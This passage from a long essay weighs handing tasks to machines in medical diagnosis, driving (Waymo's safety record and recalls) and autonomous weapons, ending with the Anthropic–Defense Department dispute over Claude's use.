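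Emanuel and colleagues are probably right that routine supervision by a less accurate doctor will do more harm than good as machines improve. But nearly all of their evidence comes from written or simulated cases, so it doesn't justify removing doctors from ordinary clinics yet. MASAI suggests another approach, which is to use the machine's risk score to allocate human attention. Radiologists there spent less time on scans that were almost certainly normal and more on doubtful ones, where a second opinion is most useful.

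### Deskilling

Doctors who rely on a machine may lose the ability to work without it, which is known as deskilling. The main direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Programs that mark possible adenomas on the screen help doctors find more of them. In one randomized trial, doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients with such a program and in 40.4% without it.

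Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centers introduced it. The share of patients in whom the doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. If that drop is real, about 60 in every 1,000 patients had an adenoma that the doctors missed but would have found a few months earlier.

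The loss may not be entirely real. The study didn't randomly assign patients to the two periods, and Sánchez lists seasonal variation and changes in the mix of patients as possible explanations. For instance, if doctors began to reserve the program for patients who seemed likely to have adenomas, the remaining patients would have had fewer. The study also can't show whether the loss lasts, or whether the doctors had lost a skill or had stopped looking as hard.

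If a machine diagnoses patients alone, it doesn't matter that doctors lose the skill, provided the hospital has some plan for when the network fails. Medicine has let other skills go when a better instrument arrived, and patients gain nothing from a skill their doctor doesn't use. But the loss does matter if the machine's safety depends on a doctor's override, because a doctor who has lost the skill will correct fewer of the machine's mistakes and overrule more of its correct answers. Emanuel and colleagues therefore treat deskilling as a reason to expect AI to outperform physicians by a wider margin, while critics of AI treat the same finding as a reason to slow down.

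Hospitals could preserve the skill by having doctors work some days without the program. But if the program is better, patients on those days get worse care for the sake of later patients, so hospitals should ask for their consent first. Practice on recorded colonoscopies would avoid that problem.

### Decisions that nobody can explain

Many diagnostic programs cannot give reasons for their conclusions that a doctor can check. The philosopher Alex London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that doctors should care more about whether a method works than whether anyone can explain it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it acted, and they still don't fully understand why lithium helps people with bipolar disorder. Medical theories that explained everything neatly, such as the balance of the humors, have also done great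 harm. London thinks that when causes are only partly understood, careful tests of accuracy protect patients better than a plausible explanation does.

The best counterexample comes from programs that researchers trained in the 1990s to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could send low-risk patients home. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described how one model had learned that asthma lowers the risk, a mistake the researchers caught because they could read the model's rules. Asthmatics in the records did die less often, because hospitals rushed those with pneumonia into intensive care. A more accurate but opaque program had probably learned the same thing, and a hospital that followed it would have sent home some of the patients in most danger.

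London can answer that the program accurately predicted who would die under the usual treatment, while the hospital wanted to know who could safely go without that treatment. Nobody had tested the program for that use. In his view, a hospital should accept an unexplained diagnosis from a system only if tests have shown that it performs well at that exact task and on the kind of patients it will diagnose.

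By that standard, some hospitals have been careless. Hundreds of them used a program from the software company Epic to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone outside the company had tested it. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alarms were false. Individual doctors couldn't have seen these error rates, because they saw the alarms one patient at a time. An explanation attached to each alarm might have made matters worse. Sánchez warns that explanations generated after the fact can increase trust without helping doctors tell right answers from wrong ones.

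London's position is the stronger one if the testing happens. Doctors often can't say how they recognized a disease at a glance, and patients rarely ask them to prove it. Explanations are still useful for finding mistakes like the one about asthma before a trial exposes patients to them.

### The right to refuse

Adults may refuse treatment even when refusal is foolish. Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argued in *The right to refuse diagnostics and treatment planning by artificial intelligence* (2020) that patients should also be able to refuse a machine's diagnosis. They gave three reasons: physicians help patients work out what they want and act on it, AI systems can be biased and opaque, and patients can reasonably worry about AI's long-term effects on health care and society.

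The objection about bias and opacity would weaken as machines improved, but the others would apply even to a perfect diagnostician. Someone can fear that medicine will become impersonal without believing that the machine is wrong about her liver, just as a person can avoid a cheap supermarket to support the village shop.

It is easy to accept that a patient may refuse to have software read her scan, but harder to accept that the clinic must then provide a doctor to do the same work. In a screening program like Sweden's, a woman who insisted on two radiologists would use time that could have gone to other women's scans. Health systems could reasonably offer a human reading while few patients ask for one, tell those who do that it finds fewer cancers, and ask them to wait longer if necessary. A patient shouldn't need a good reason to refuse, but her choice shouldn't place a heavy burden on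 other patients.

The same respect for choice supports a patient's right to a machine's opinion when the doctor would prefer to do without it, a right that Ploug and Holm did not defend. A patient whose doctor has found nothing for three years has at least as strong an interest in getting the machine's opinion as another patient has in avoiding it.

### Telling, advising and caring

Diagnosis is only part of a doctor's work. The surgeon Ewen Harrison, commenting on the emergency-room study through the Science Media Centre, called suggesting diagnoses "one of the central tasks of doctors and nurses". Somebody must also tell the patient the diagnosis, help choose a treatment and look after them during it.

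A correct diagnosis often leaves the choice of treatment open. Suppose a scan finds a small, slow-growing prostate cancer in a man of 74. Surgery might prevent him from dying of it at 85, but it might also leave him incontinent at 75. The right choice depends on how much he minds each risk, and diagnosing the tumor more accurately doesn't resolve that.

Machines can do more than the first step, however. In a study by Liévin and colleagues that used actors as patients, graders judged 95% of an AI's first-visit treatment plans appropriate, compared with 72% of those by primary care physicians. A program could also ask the man about his fears, possibly more patiently than a surgeon who has eleven other patients that morning. So it would be a mistake to defend the doctor's role here by assuming machines will always do it badly.

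A better defense is that many patients "want humans to guide them through life or death decisions", as quoted by Angelo (2026) in *Fortune*. A doctor who recommends an operation can be there if it goes wrong, and has to face the patient. Some people will care about that more than others. Whether a robot should ever tell someone that a disease is incurable is partly a question about which jobs to reserve for people.

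None of this is a reason for the same person to do the diagnosing. A doctor can sit with a frightened patient just as well if a machine read the scan, and may have more time to do so. Whether the doctor gets that time depends on the employer, since a hospital that saves 44% of its radiologists' reading time can let them have longer conversations with patients or employ fewer radiologists.

### Where machines already act without a doctor

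Regulators have let machines act alone in a few narrow tasks. In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration authorized a program that examines photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes and gives a result without a specialist's review. In the 900-patient trial behind that decision, the program detected the disease in 87.2% of those who had it and correctly cleared 90.7% of those who did not. In Europe, a program called ChestLink has been approved since 2022 to report on chest X-rays by itself, but only those it classifies as normal with high confidence, and radiologists read the rest.

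Utah went further in January 2026 by letting a program renew prescriptions. The company Doctronic began offering renewals of about 190 common drugs for chronic conditions, under a state scheme that relaxes some rules for AI experiments. The exclusions included painkillers and drugs for attention deficit disorder. Doctors were to check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the program could handle that class alone. The company also took out malpractice insurance for the program, so that an injured patient would have someone to sue.

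A program that renews prescriptions could help considerably even if it is no better than a doctor, because patients who run out of blood pressure pills often go without when their clinic has no appointments. A doctor has already made the diagnosis, and most renewals are routine. But a doctor who renews a prescription in person may notice that the patient has become short of breath since the last visit, while the program will detect this only if its questions cover it.

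## Driving, and the argument for taking a task away from people

Bad drivers endanger strangers as well as themselves, so if machines come to drive more safely than people, we will have to ask whether people should still be allowed to drive.

### Human drivers as drunk robots

Sparrow and Howard (2017), in *When human beings are like drunk robots*, noticed that engineers always began their talks on driverless cars with the number of road deaths, then about 1.25 million a year worldwide. The two philosophers concluded that the case for the cars is an ethical one, and they took it further than the engineers had. They argued that it is wrong to sell driverless cars as long as they are no safer than human drivers. Once the cars are safer for other people on the road, human driving should in their view be illegal, because anyone who takes the wheel will be "the moral equivalent of a drunk robot".

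The argument has four steps:

1. People may risk their own lives, but they have a much weaker right to endanger others who haven't agreed to it.
2. The public puts up with the danger from drivers because car travel is useful and has always needed a driver.
3. A driverless car provides the same travel with less danger to others.
4. A person who still insists on driving therefore adds a danger that the journey doesn't require, as a drunk driver does, and the law should forbid it.

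Step 1 makes the argument depend on harm to others. If driverless cars protected only their own passengers, driving would be like mountain climbing, a risk adults may choose for themselves.

Sparrow and Howard rejected the compromise of a car that drives itself while a person watches and takes over in an emergency. Like other people who supervise reliable machines, the person would soon stop checking, and would then need at least 2 seconds, and sometimes more than 30, to understand what was happening. At 65 miles an hour, a car travels about 190 feet in 2 seconds and half a mile in 30.

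Step 4 is easier to attack. Speed limiters in cars would also save other people's lives, yet almost nobody thinks driving without one is like driving drunk. Sparrow and Howard reply that the public will have less sympathy for people who insist on driving than for people who refuse speed limiters, because a limiter takes something away from drivers while a driverless car relieves them of a chore. That is a plausible prediction about public opinion, but it doesn't show that imposing one risk is more wrong than imposing the other. People accept some avoidable danger from one another, so the argument works only if human drivers add a lot of it.

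### Waymo's safety record

The best evidence comes from Waymo, a sister company of Google whose cars carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. By the end of June 2026, the cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. By Waymo's analysis, they had 0.67 crashes that injured someone per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 expected of average human drivers. They also had 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, about 3 instead of the expected 58.

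The people outside the car matter most to Sparrow and Howard's argument. Waymo's cars had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians and 9 that injured cyclists. Human drivers would have had about 93 and about 65 over the same distance. Waymo doesn't yet report deaths separately because its cars have driven too few miles. About 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven, so average drivers would have had only about three deaths over this distance.

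Waymo's researchers build the human baseline from police crash reports and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where the cars operate. They count only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways. Busy districts have more crashes, so the researchers weight each district in the human figure by its share of Waymo's driving. They also raise the human injury rate, because federal researchers estimate that people fail to report 32% of injury crashes to the police, while Waymo must report every crash in which someone alleges an injury.

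The result depends heavily on which cities are included. Waymo's own injury-crash rate varies little, from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, but the human rate varies from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The reduction is therefore 90% in San Francisco and only 65% in Los Angeles. Without San Francisco, the overall reduction would be about 73%. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes as well, it would be about 60%. That estimate would be too low, since people do leave crashes unreported, but even then the cars would be much safer than human drivers.

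Other gaps are harder to correct for. None of these cities gets much snow, and the researchers lack the data to adjust for time of day. Goodall (2021) points out in *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles* that average crash rates include drunk and distracted drivers, so beating the average is a modest achievement. Waymo's cars are also newer than most, but this seems to explain little of the difference. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, studied insurance claims over 25 million miles and found that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than all drivers and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models.

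Much of this research comes from Waymo's employees and partners, although anyone can download the data and check the results. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, did its own analysis. Its researchers had to judge which crashes were serious enough for a human driver to have reported to the police. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* counts 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.3 per million. IIHS isn't a complete outsider, since Waymo's website quotes its chief research officer under the heading "Research Partners".

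By Waymo's figures, average human drivers have 5.6 times as many injury crashes per mile as its cars. A federal study in Virginia Beach estimated that a driver at the usual American alcohol limit is about four times as likely to crash as a sober one. The two studies measured different things, but they suggest that having an average person drive instead of a Waymo car may raise the risk of a crash at least as much as drinking to the legal limit does. Even a careful driver with half the average number of injury crashes would have nearly three times Waymo's rate.

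### Errors that a careful driver might not make

In early November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction zone on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. According to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026), California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from freeways starting 11 November, and Waymo then paused freeway rides elsewhere.

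Waymo had already tried to fix this problem. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reported a recall in June after cars drove past ramp closures into construction sites. The new recall covers all 4,488 cars and lists eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. None caused a collision. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) explains that at the end of November, the company's only remedy was to keep the cars off freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that California's ban will last until Waymo corrects the problem.

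The other November recall concerned police hand signals. A Waymo car was following an officer's directions at an intersection when something briefly blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed. The company finished updating the software on 6 November, before it filed the recall. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) adds that federal investigators are asking why the cars keep passing stopped school buses, and that most of these incidents happened after an update meant to prevent them. Federal agencies are also investigating a January crash in which a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica.

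A careful driver who sees cones and workers stays out of the lane, but human drivers as a group are dangerous in work zones too. Crashes there killed about 900 people in the United States in 2023. The freeway incidents also don't contradict Waymo's record, which covers only surface streets and counts only crashes. But they show a danger to a small group that may not show up in a crash total, because a car can narrowly miss a road crew many times before it hits someone. California responded proportionately by banning the cars from the roads where they had failed and leaving them on city streets, where their record is good.

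### The cost of waiting for safer cars

Regulators have to decide how safe self-driving cars must be before the public can use them. When Australia's National Transport Commission left ethics out of a consultation on this, Sparrow and Howard objected in a submission from Monash University (2018). They argued that setting any safety standard is an ethical decision, because it sets an acceptable level of harm.

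The research organization RAND tried to estimate how many additional road deaths a strict standard would lead to. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes a model that compares road deaths with and without driverless cars. Users enter their own assumptions about how fast people will adopt the cars and how fast the cars will improve.

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) presents two of the 500 futures the researchers examined. In the first, cars that are 10% safer than the average driver go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035 and do 80% of all driving after 40 years. They save 1.1 million American lives by 2070. In the second, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. People then adopt them faster, but the cars save only 580,000 lives by 2070. In all 500 futures, introducing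 the cars early saved more lives in the long term. Kalra's spouse was president of a company developing driverless vehicles at the time, though RAND says this did not influence the work.

A simpler example with invented numbers shows where such results come from. Suppose human drivers would cause 400,000 deaths per decade if they did all the driving, and driverless cars don't change how far people travel. In the three decades after their launch, driverless cars do 10%, 40% and 80% of the driving. If a country launches them now, they are 10% safer than human drivers in the first decade, 50% safer in the second and 90% safer in the third. If it waits ten years while developers keep testing, they are 90% safer from the start.

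The number of lives saved in each decade is 400,000 × the cars' share of driving × the reduction in risk. Launching now saves 4,000 + 80,000 + 288,000 = 372,000 lives in thirty years. Waiting saves none in the first decade and 36,000 + 144,000 = 180,000 in the next two, which is 192,000 fewer than launching now. The table changes one assumption at a time, and a negative number in the last column means that waiting saves more lives.

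| Changed assumption | Saved by launching now | Saved by waiting | Lives lost by waiting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 372,000 | 180,000 | 192,000 |
| The first cars are 10% more dangerous than people | 364,000 | 180,000 | 184,000 |
| Cars launched now never get more than 10% safer | 52,000 | 180,000 | −128,000 |
| After the wait, the cars do 40% and then 80% of driving | 372,000 | 432,000 | −60,000 |
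| A backlash holds cars launched now to 10% of driving in the second decade and 40% in the third | 168,000 | 180,000 | −12,000 |

The cars' safety at launch barely affects the result, because few people use them then. The result depends mainly on whether waiting delays the time when machines do most of the driving. If people trust cars that have passed a strict test and adopt them quickly enough to make up for the later start, waiting saves lives.

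Launching early is also worthwhile only if the cars improve. A year earlier, RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) had warned that a standard of "safer than average" might lead makers to aim for that and no higher. Kalra also feared that one bad crash could cause a backlash that would "grind the industry to a halt", and thought the best standard was probably somewhere between slightly better than people and nearly perfect.

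Waymo's record makes the choice between deploying driverless cars now and waiting for better ones easier than it looked in 2017. In an early Swiss Re study covering only 3.8 million miles, its cars had 76% fewer property damage claims per mile than human drivers and no injury claims. The company didn't have to put millions of mediocre cars on the road to get good ones. On the city streets where its cars now drive, waiting would mean about three more injury crashes for every million miles that people drive instead. Nobody has comparable evidence for freeways or snow.

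### Reasons to let people keep driving

A ban on human driving would put taxi and truck drivers out of work, but other objections concern everyone on the road. One is that driverless cars would create new victims. If road deaths fell from 40,000 to 10,000 a year, some of the 10,000 would be people whom a human driver would not have hit. But people would also die if the change were delayed, and nobody knows beforehand who will be in either group, so everyone has a reason to want the change if it makes everyone safer.

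The objection is more serious if some people would be in more danger than before. Sparrow and Howard pointed out that a small number of young or reckless drivers cause most road deaths, so a self-driving car could be safer than the average driver but more dangerous than most drivers. A careful driver who switched to it would give up some of her own safety for the sake of others. They expected engineers to close this gap quickly, and on city streets Waymo probably has. Road crews are a better example today, since they could be in more danger even as total deaths fell. That is a reason to keep self-driving cars away from work zones until the problem is fixed, but it doesn't give anyone else a right to drive.

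Pedestrians never agreed to share the street with driverless cars, but they never agreed to share it with human drivers either. No city can get everyone's consent, so the fairest substitute is to expose people to less danger and give them a say through their government. They can reasonably demand public crash records and a regulator that can suspend permits. Meeting those demands may slow the switch to driverless cars, but they aren't a reason to keep human drivers, who are more dangerous.

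Many people love to drive, and that would be an objection to banning it even if driverless cars were perfect. Sparrow and Howard accept that a car can become an extension of its driver and a means of expressing personality. But one person's pleasure can't justify much danger to strangers, just as it doesn't justify drunk driving. It can justify a little danger, since hardly anyone objects to a Sunday drive in the country. So pleasure is a good reason to keep driving legal on racetracks and perhaps on empty rural roads, but not outside a school. Freedom of movement supports both sides, because driverless cars would also give it to people who are blind or too frail to drive.

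The best reason to keep human driving legal is the danger of depending on a few companies. Sparrow and Howard expected most people to give up their own cars and buy rides from companies that own fleets. Such a company could raise prices, record every journey or refuse to take someone to a protest, however safely its cars drove. Cars that run the same software also fail together. During a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped at dark traffic lights and blocked the streets. When the company paused freeway rides in November 2026, people could still drive themselves on the freeway. Under a ban on human driving, a similar pause by a dominant company could leave a whole region without cars during a wildfire.

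Governments could reduce this danger by requiring several independent suppliers, limiting what companies may record and making them carry everyone. Until they do, people should be free to drive themselves. Allowing people to drive only in emergencies would not be enough, because they would be out of practice when they had to.

A ban would also be premature because Waymo has fewer than 4,500 cars in 15 metropolitan areas, while Americans own nearly 300 million vehicles. Sparrow and Howard thought an immediate ban on all human driving was less likely than a law against manually driving a car on public roads if it could drive itself. Such a law would be much fairer than a general ban because it would affect only people who already had a safer alternative. But it would also give people who love driving a reason to keep an old car.

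## Weapons that choose their own targets

Once someone switches on an autonomous weapon, it can find, choose and attack a target without further human action. Unlike a driverless car, which kills only when something goes wrong, it kills when it works as intended. Better performance therefore can't remove the harm, only direct it at people whom the laws of war allow soldiers to attack. Weizenbaum expected speech recognition to bring such weapons closer, but better sensors and image recognition contributed more to their development.

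### Who chooses the target

Diplomats have argued for years about which weapons count as autonomous, mostly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The *Rolling Text* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025), a draft by the treaty's expert group, covers any weapon system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening. A weapon still counts if an operator sets the target's parameters in advance.

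AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 128 countries agreed on a definition in September. In a United Nations transcript of the talks, the chair explains that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on what its designers built it for. Officers who identify a particular column of tanks and send a missile after it have chosen the target themselves, whereas a drone sent to attack any tank it finds in a valley chooses its own target.

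People control some weapons more closely than others. A drone pilot who picks out a truck and fires at it has chosen the target. The American Phalanx, a gun carried on ships, can shoot down incoming missiles by itself while a sailor watches and can stop it. The Israeli Harpy flies over an area until it detects a radar signal, then dives into the source, and nobody chooses which radar it will hit.

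Both approval and a veto put a human in the loop, but they differ in what happens if that person does nothing. If the operator is distracted, a weapon that needs approval does not fire, while one that the operator can only veto does. A veto is also of little use without time to think. In March 2003, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait classified a returning British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. Its crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

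### Arkin's case for robot soldiers

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) that machines could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. He cited a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which fewer than half agreed that they should treat all noncombatants with dignity and respect. About a tenth admitted to hitting noncombatants or damaging property unnecessarily, and angry troops were much more likely to have done so.

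A robot doesn't want revenge for a dead friend or need to protect itself, so it can hold fire until it is sure, while a frightened soldier might shoot first. Arkin added that people under stress fit new information to what they already expect. In 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* mistook a climbing Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people.

He designed a software component, the "ethical governor", to sit between a robot's target selection and its weapon. In outline, it works like this:

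1. The robot's sensors propose a target and estimate how likely the identification is to be right.
2. The governor checks whether the robot's orders require an attack on that kind of target. If they don't, the robot holds its fire.
3. It checks a list of prohibitions, such as attacking a hospital or someone who has surrendered. A single violation blocks the shot.
4. It estimates the civilian harm from each available weapon and firing position and chooses the least harmful option. If even that would do too much harm for the military gain, the robot doesn't fire.

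Every step depends on the robot identifying the target correctly. If it has labeled a shepherd with a rifle as a fighter, the governor will apply the law to the wrong facts. Even a good recognition system can make this mistake often where fighters are rare. Suppose a town has 1,000 adults, of whom 20 are fighters, and the system classifies 95% of fighters and 95% of civilians correctly. It will label 19 fighters and 49 civilians as fighters, so 72% of its proposed targets will be civilians. At 99.9% accuracy, it would label about 20 fighters and one civilian as fighters. In a desert tank battle, the 95% system might harm few civilians because it would encounter almost none.

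The law makes the problem harder because it protects people according to what they are doing. Civilians lose protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting, and a fighter gains it by surrendering or being too badly wounded to fight. A camera can detect a rifle, but whether the man holding it is guarding goats or waiting to attack a convoy depends on his intentions. Soldiers also get this wrong, and a machine could in principle do better. Arkin accepted that robots were not ready and supported a moratorium until they could meet the standard.

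Obeying the law is also a modest goal, because the law permits a lot of killing. George Orwell wrote that, in the Spanish Civil War, he chose not to shoot an enemy soldier who was running half-dressed and holding up his trousers. The man was a lawful target, and a robot that followed Arkin's rules could have shot him. A machine would feel no anger, but it would also feel no pity, though judging by Arkin's survey, anger seems to be more common among soldiers than pity like Orwell's.

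### The responsibility gap

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" for cases where a machine causes harm and no person can fairly be held responsible. People usually blame a machine's operator because the operator knows how it behaves and can control it. Matthias argued that this reasoning fails for machines that keep learning after they leave the factory, since neither the maker nor the operator can predict how the machines will behave.

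Robert Sparrow, who later co-wrote the argument against human driving, applied this to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007):

1. Fighting a war justly requires that somebody can fairly be responsible for the deaths in it.
2. The programmers are not responsible if they warned the army that the weapon might choose the wrong target.
3. The commander is not responsible, because the order to use the weapon didn't determine which target it would choose.
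4. The machine is not responsible, because it can't suffer and so nobody can punish it.
5. Nobody is therefore responsible, and it is wrong to use the weapon.

Step 3 is the weakest. A commander who releases a weapon knowing that one in 200 of its attacks hits civilians has chosen to take that risk and answers for it, just as an artillery officer answers for firing inaccurate shells near a village. If the commander has no idea how often the weapon will err, releasing it is reckless, and people can blame the commander for that. Sparrow's argument works only for a weapon that is unpredictable enough to excuse the commander but predictable enough that using it isn't reckless, and few weapons could be both.

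A legal gap may remain even if the moral one closes. Prosecutors in war crimes cases usually have to prove intent or knowledge, so an officer who took a bad risk might escape conviction. ThePrint reports that the chair of the UN talks said in March 2026 that some countries want new rules because the laws of war bind states and people but not machines, while Russia and the United States think existing law is enough. *Box V* (2026), a statement by the treaty campaign Stop Killer Robots, welcomes draft wording under which responsibility cannot pass to a machine, but that wording doesn't identify who should be held responsible instead. Legislatures could do that by making reckless deployment a crime and requiring a named officer to authorize each use.

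Having a person choose the target doesn't guarantee that anyone will be held accountable for the strike either. In August 2021, American drone operators followed a white car around Kabul for about eight hours before firing on it. They killed ten civilians, seven of them children, and the Pentagon punished nobody.

### Killing by machine and human dignity

Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, made a different objection to autonomous weapons in 2012. He argued that taking a life is justified only if somebody has considered whether that particular killing is necessary in the circumstances. This requires understanding what a human life is worth, which a machine can't do, even if it can match a person against a description. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on unlawful killings, added in a 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council that a human being should make the decision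 and bear the moral burden of it. On this view, letting a machine kill people treats them as objects to clear away, even if they are lawful targets.

An obvious objection is that killing people with artillery shows them no more respect than killing them with a robot. A howitzer crew fires at a map reference without knowing who is there, and few people think the victims suffer a special indignity. Asaro and Heyns can answer that an officer at least decided to attack that place at that moment. But the officer may have known nothing about the people there, in which case the decision can't have included much thought about the worth of their lives.

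A land mine fits their argument better, because nobody decides to kill the person who steps on it. More than 160 countries have banned antipersonnel mines, but mainly because they keep killing farmers and children for decades after a war. If a mine could harm only enemy soldiers and switched itself off when the fighting stopped, far fewer countries would probably have banned it.

The dignity argument also compares a machine with a thoughtful soldier. A terrified 19-year-old who fires through a door isn't contemplating the value of the life behind it. Human judgment makes a difference to the victim only if soldiers exercise it, and Arkin's survey suggests that many don't. Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist who opposes autonomous weapons, warned in 2019 against relying on dignity alone because the word means too many different things.

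### If the machine killed fewer civilians

A weapon that reliably recognized civilians would answer the objection about mistaken identity. It would also narrow the responsibility gap, because commanders would know from the testing needed to establish its record what risk they were taking. The dignity objection would remain, but it would have to outweigh the lives saved. Suppose capturing a town would kill 100 civilians if soldiers fought and 20 if machines did. The town's residents would probably choose the machines, and it is odd to protect their dignity by overriding their choice. Enemy soldiers have less to gain, since a more accurate machine is more likely to kill them.

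Better targeting also makes an army of machines more dangerous in the hands of rulers who want to use force against their own people. Such rulers have always needed willing soldiers, and soldiers sometimes refuse. During the Soviet coup of August 1991, an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed. Arkin's governor is also supposed to block unlawful orders, but whoever controls the software can edit its list of prohibitions.

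This seems a stronger principled objection than the one based on dignity, because it doesn't depend on what a dying soldier would think of the weapon. The concern is that a few people would control force that needs nobody else's cooperation, so it applies more to thousands of armed drones than to a ship's gun that can only shoot down missiles. Critics also fear that governments will start wars more readily if their own soldiers aren't at risk. That is plausible, though it applies equally to cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones.

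### The strike on a school in Minab

A more immediate problem is whether human approval of strikes means much when machines propose targets quickly. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a strike on a school in the city of Minab killed about 120 children. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the software company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

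Less is known about why the school was hit. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's language model Claude at the time. In June, The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike. The military also says that people decide, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

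No public evidence indicates that a machine chose and attacked the school by itself. If the officials' account is right, human approval failed to prevent the strike, and a ban on fully autonomous weapons would not have prevented it either.

The pace of the strikes doesn't show how carefully anyone checked the targets. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but 20 teams working in parallel would have had almost half an hour for each. Planners may also have spent weeks reviewing targets before the war began. The pace does matter for catching changes since that review, because somebody has to check each target again shortly before the strike.

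Reviewing a machine's proposed targets helps only if the reviewer has better information than the machine. Suppose 10 of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong because the records are old. Reviewers with recent images who catch 80% of such mistakes would let 2 through, while reviewers who check each target against the same old records would let all 10 through, however long they took. Even with good information, a reviewer may defer to the machine, as doctors do when a program suggests the wrong diagnosis.

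A military that wanted human approval to be an effective check could require a recent image of every building it plans to hit, assign someone to look for reasons not to strike, and limit how many targets one person approves in a shift. These rules would slow the attack, and an army at war has reasons to hurry. But it can usually delay a strike on a building by an hour, while a ship's gun has to stop an incoming missile immediately.

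### Anthropic and the Defense Department

The war began the day after a deadline in a dispute over how the American military could use Claude. The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used the model in military operations since 2024. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute as an appeals court later described it. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to include a term allowing "any lawful use" in its AI contracts. On 24 February, he gave Amodei three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused two days later.

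The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that month that it had no interest in autonomous weapons without human involvement or in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted is illegal. If that was true, the two sides mostly disagreed about who should set the limits. An administration official quoted by Fox News wrote that control over military operations belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company".

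Anthropic had reason to want more than an assurance. American law doesn't ban autonomous weapons, and the department's own 2023 directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over force without requiring a person to approve each target. A contract for any lawful use could therefore allow a weapon that chooses its own targets. The law also leaves room for broad surveillance, because agencies can buy location records and other data about Americans without a warrant. A court brief from two civil liberties groups, ACLU and CDT (2026), describes how much data the department and other agencies collect and the dangers of applying AI to it.

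The company defended its two limits for different reasons. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), it opposed use in autonomous weapons because it considered AI not yet reliable enough, and it opposed domestic surveillance on principle, as a violation of fundamental rights.

On 3 March, Hegseth declared Claude a supply chain risk, a label the government had not previously applied in a dispute like this one. The department then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. It also barred contractors from using the company as a subcontractor, according to an April order of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court. Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results.

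On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco set aside one designation, which she found to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Lin also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and Hegseth's order that military contractors not do any business with it. On 25 September, the appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one, under a 2018 law on procurement security. The majority accepted that Anthropic had good intentions but thought the law was about what the company does to its product, whatever its motives.

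The department's most serious argument was that Claude might stop working in the middle of an operation. Its officials cited an episode in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Anthropic replied that it had no "kill switch" and suggested the episode was a misunderstanding. The judges in the majority pointed out that the company shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version, and that the military can't keep using old versions forever.

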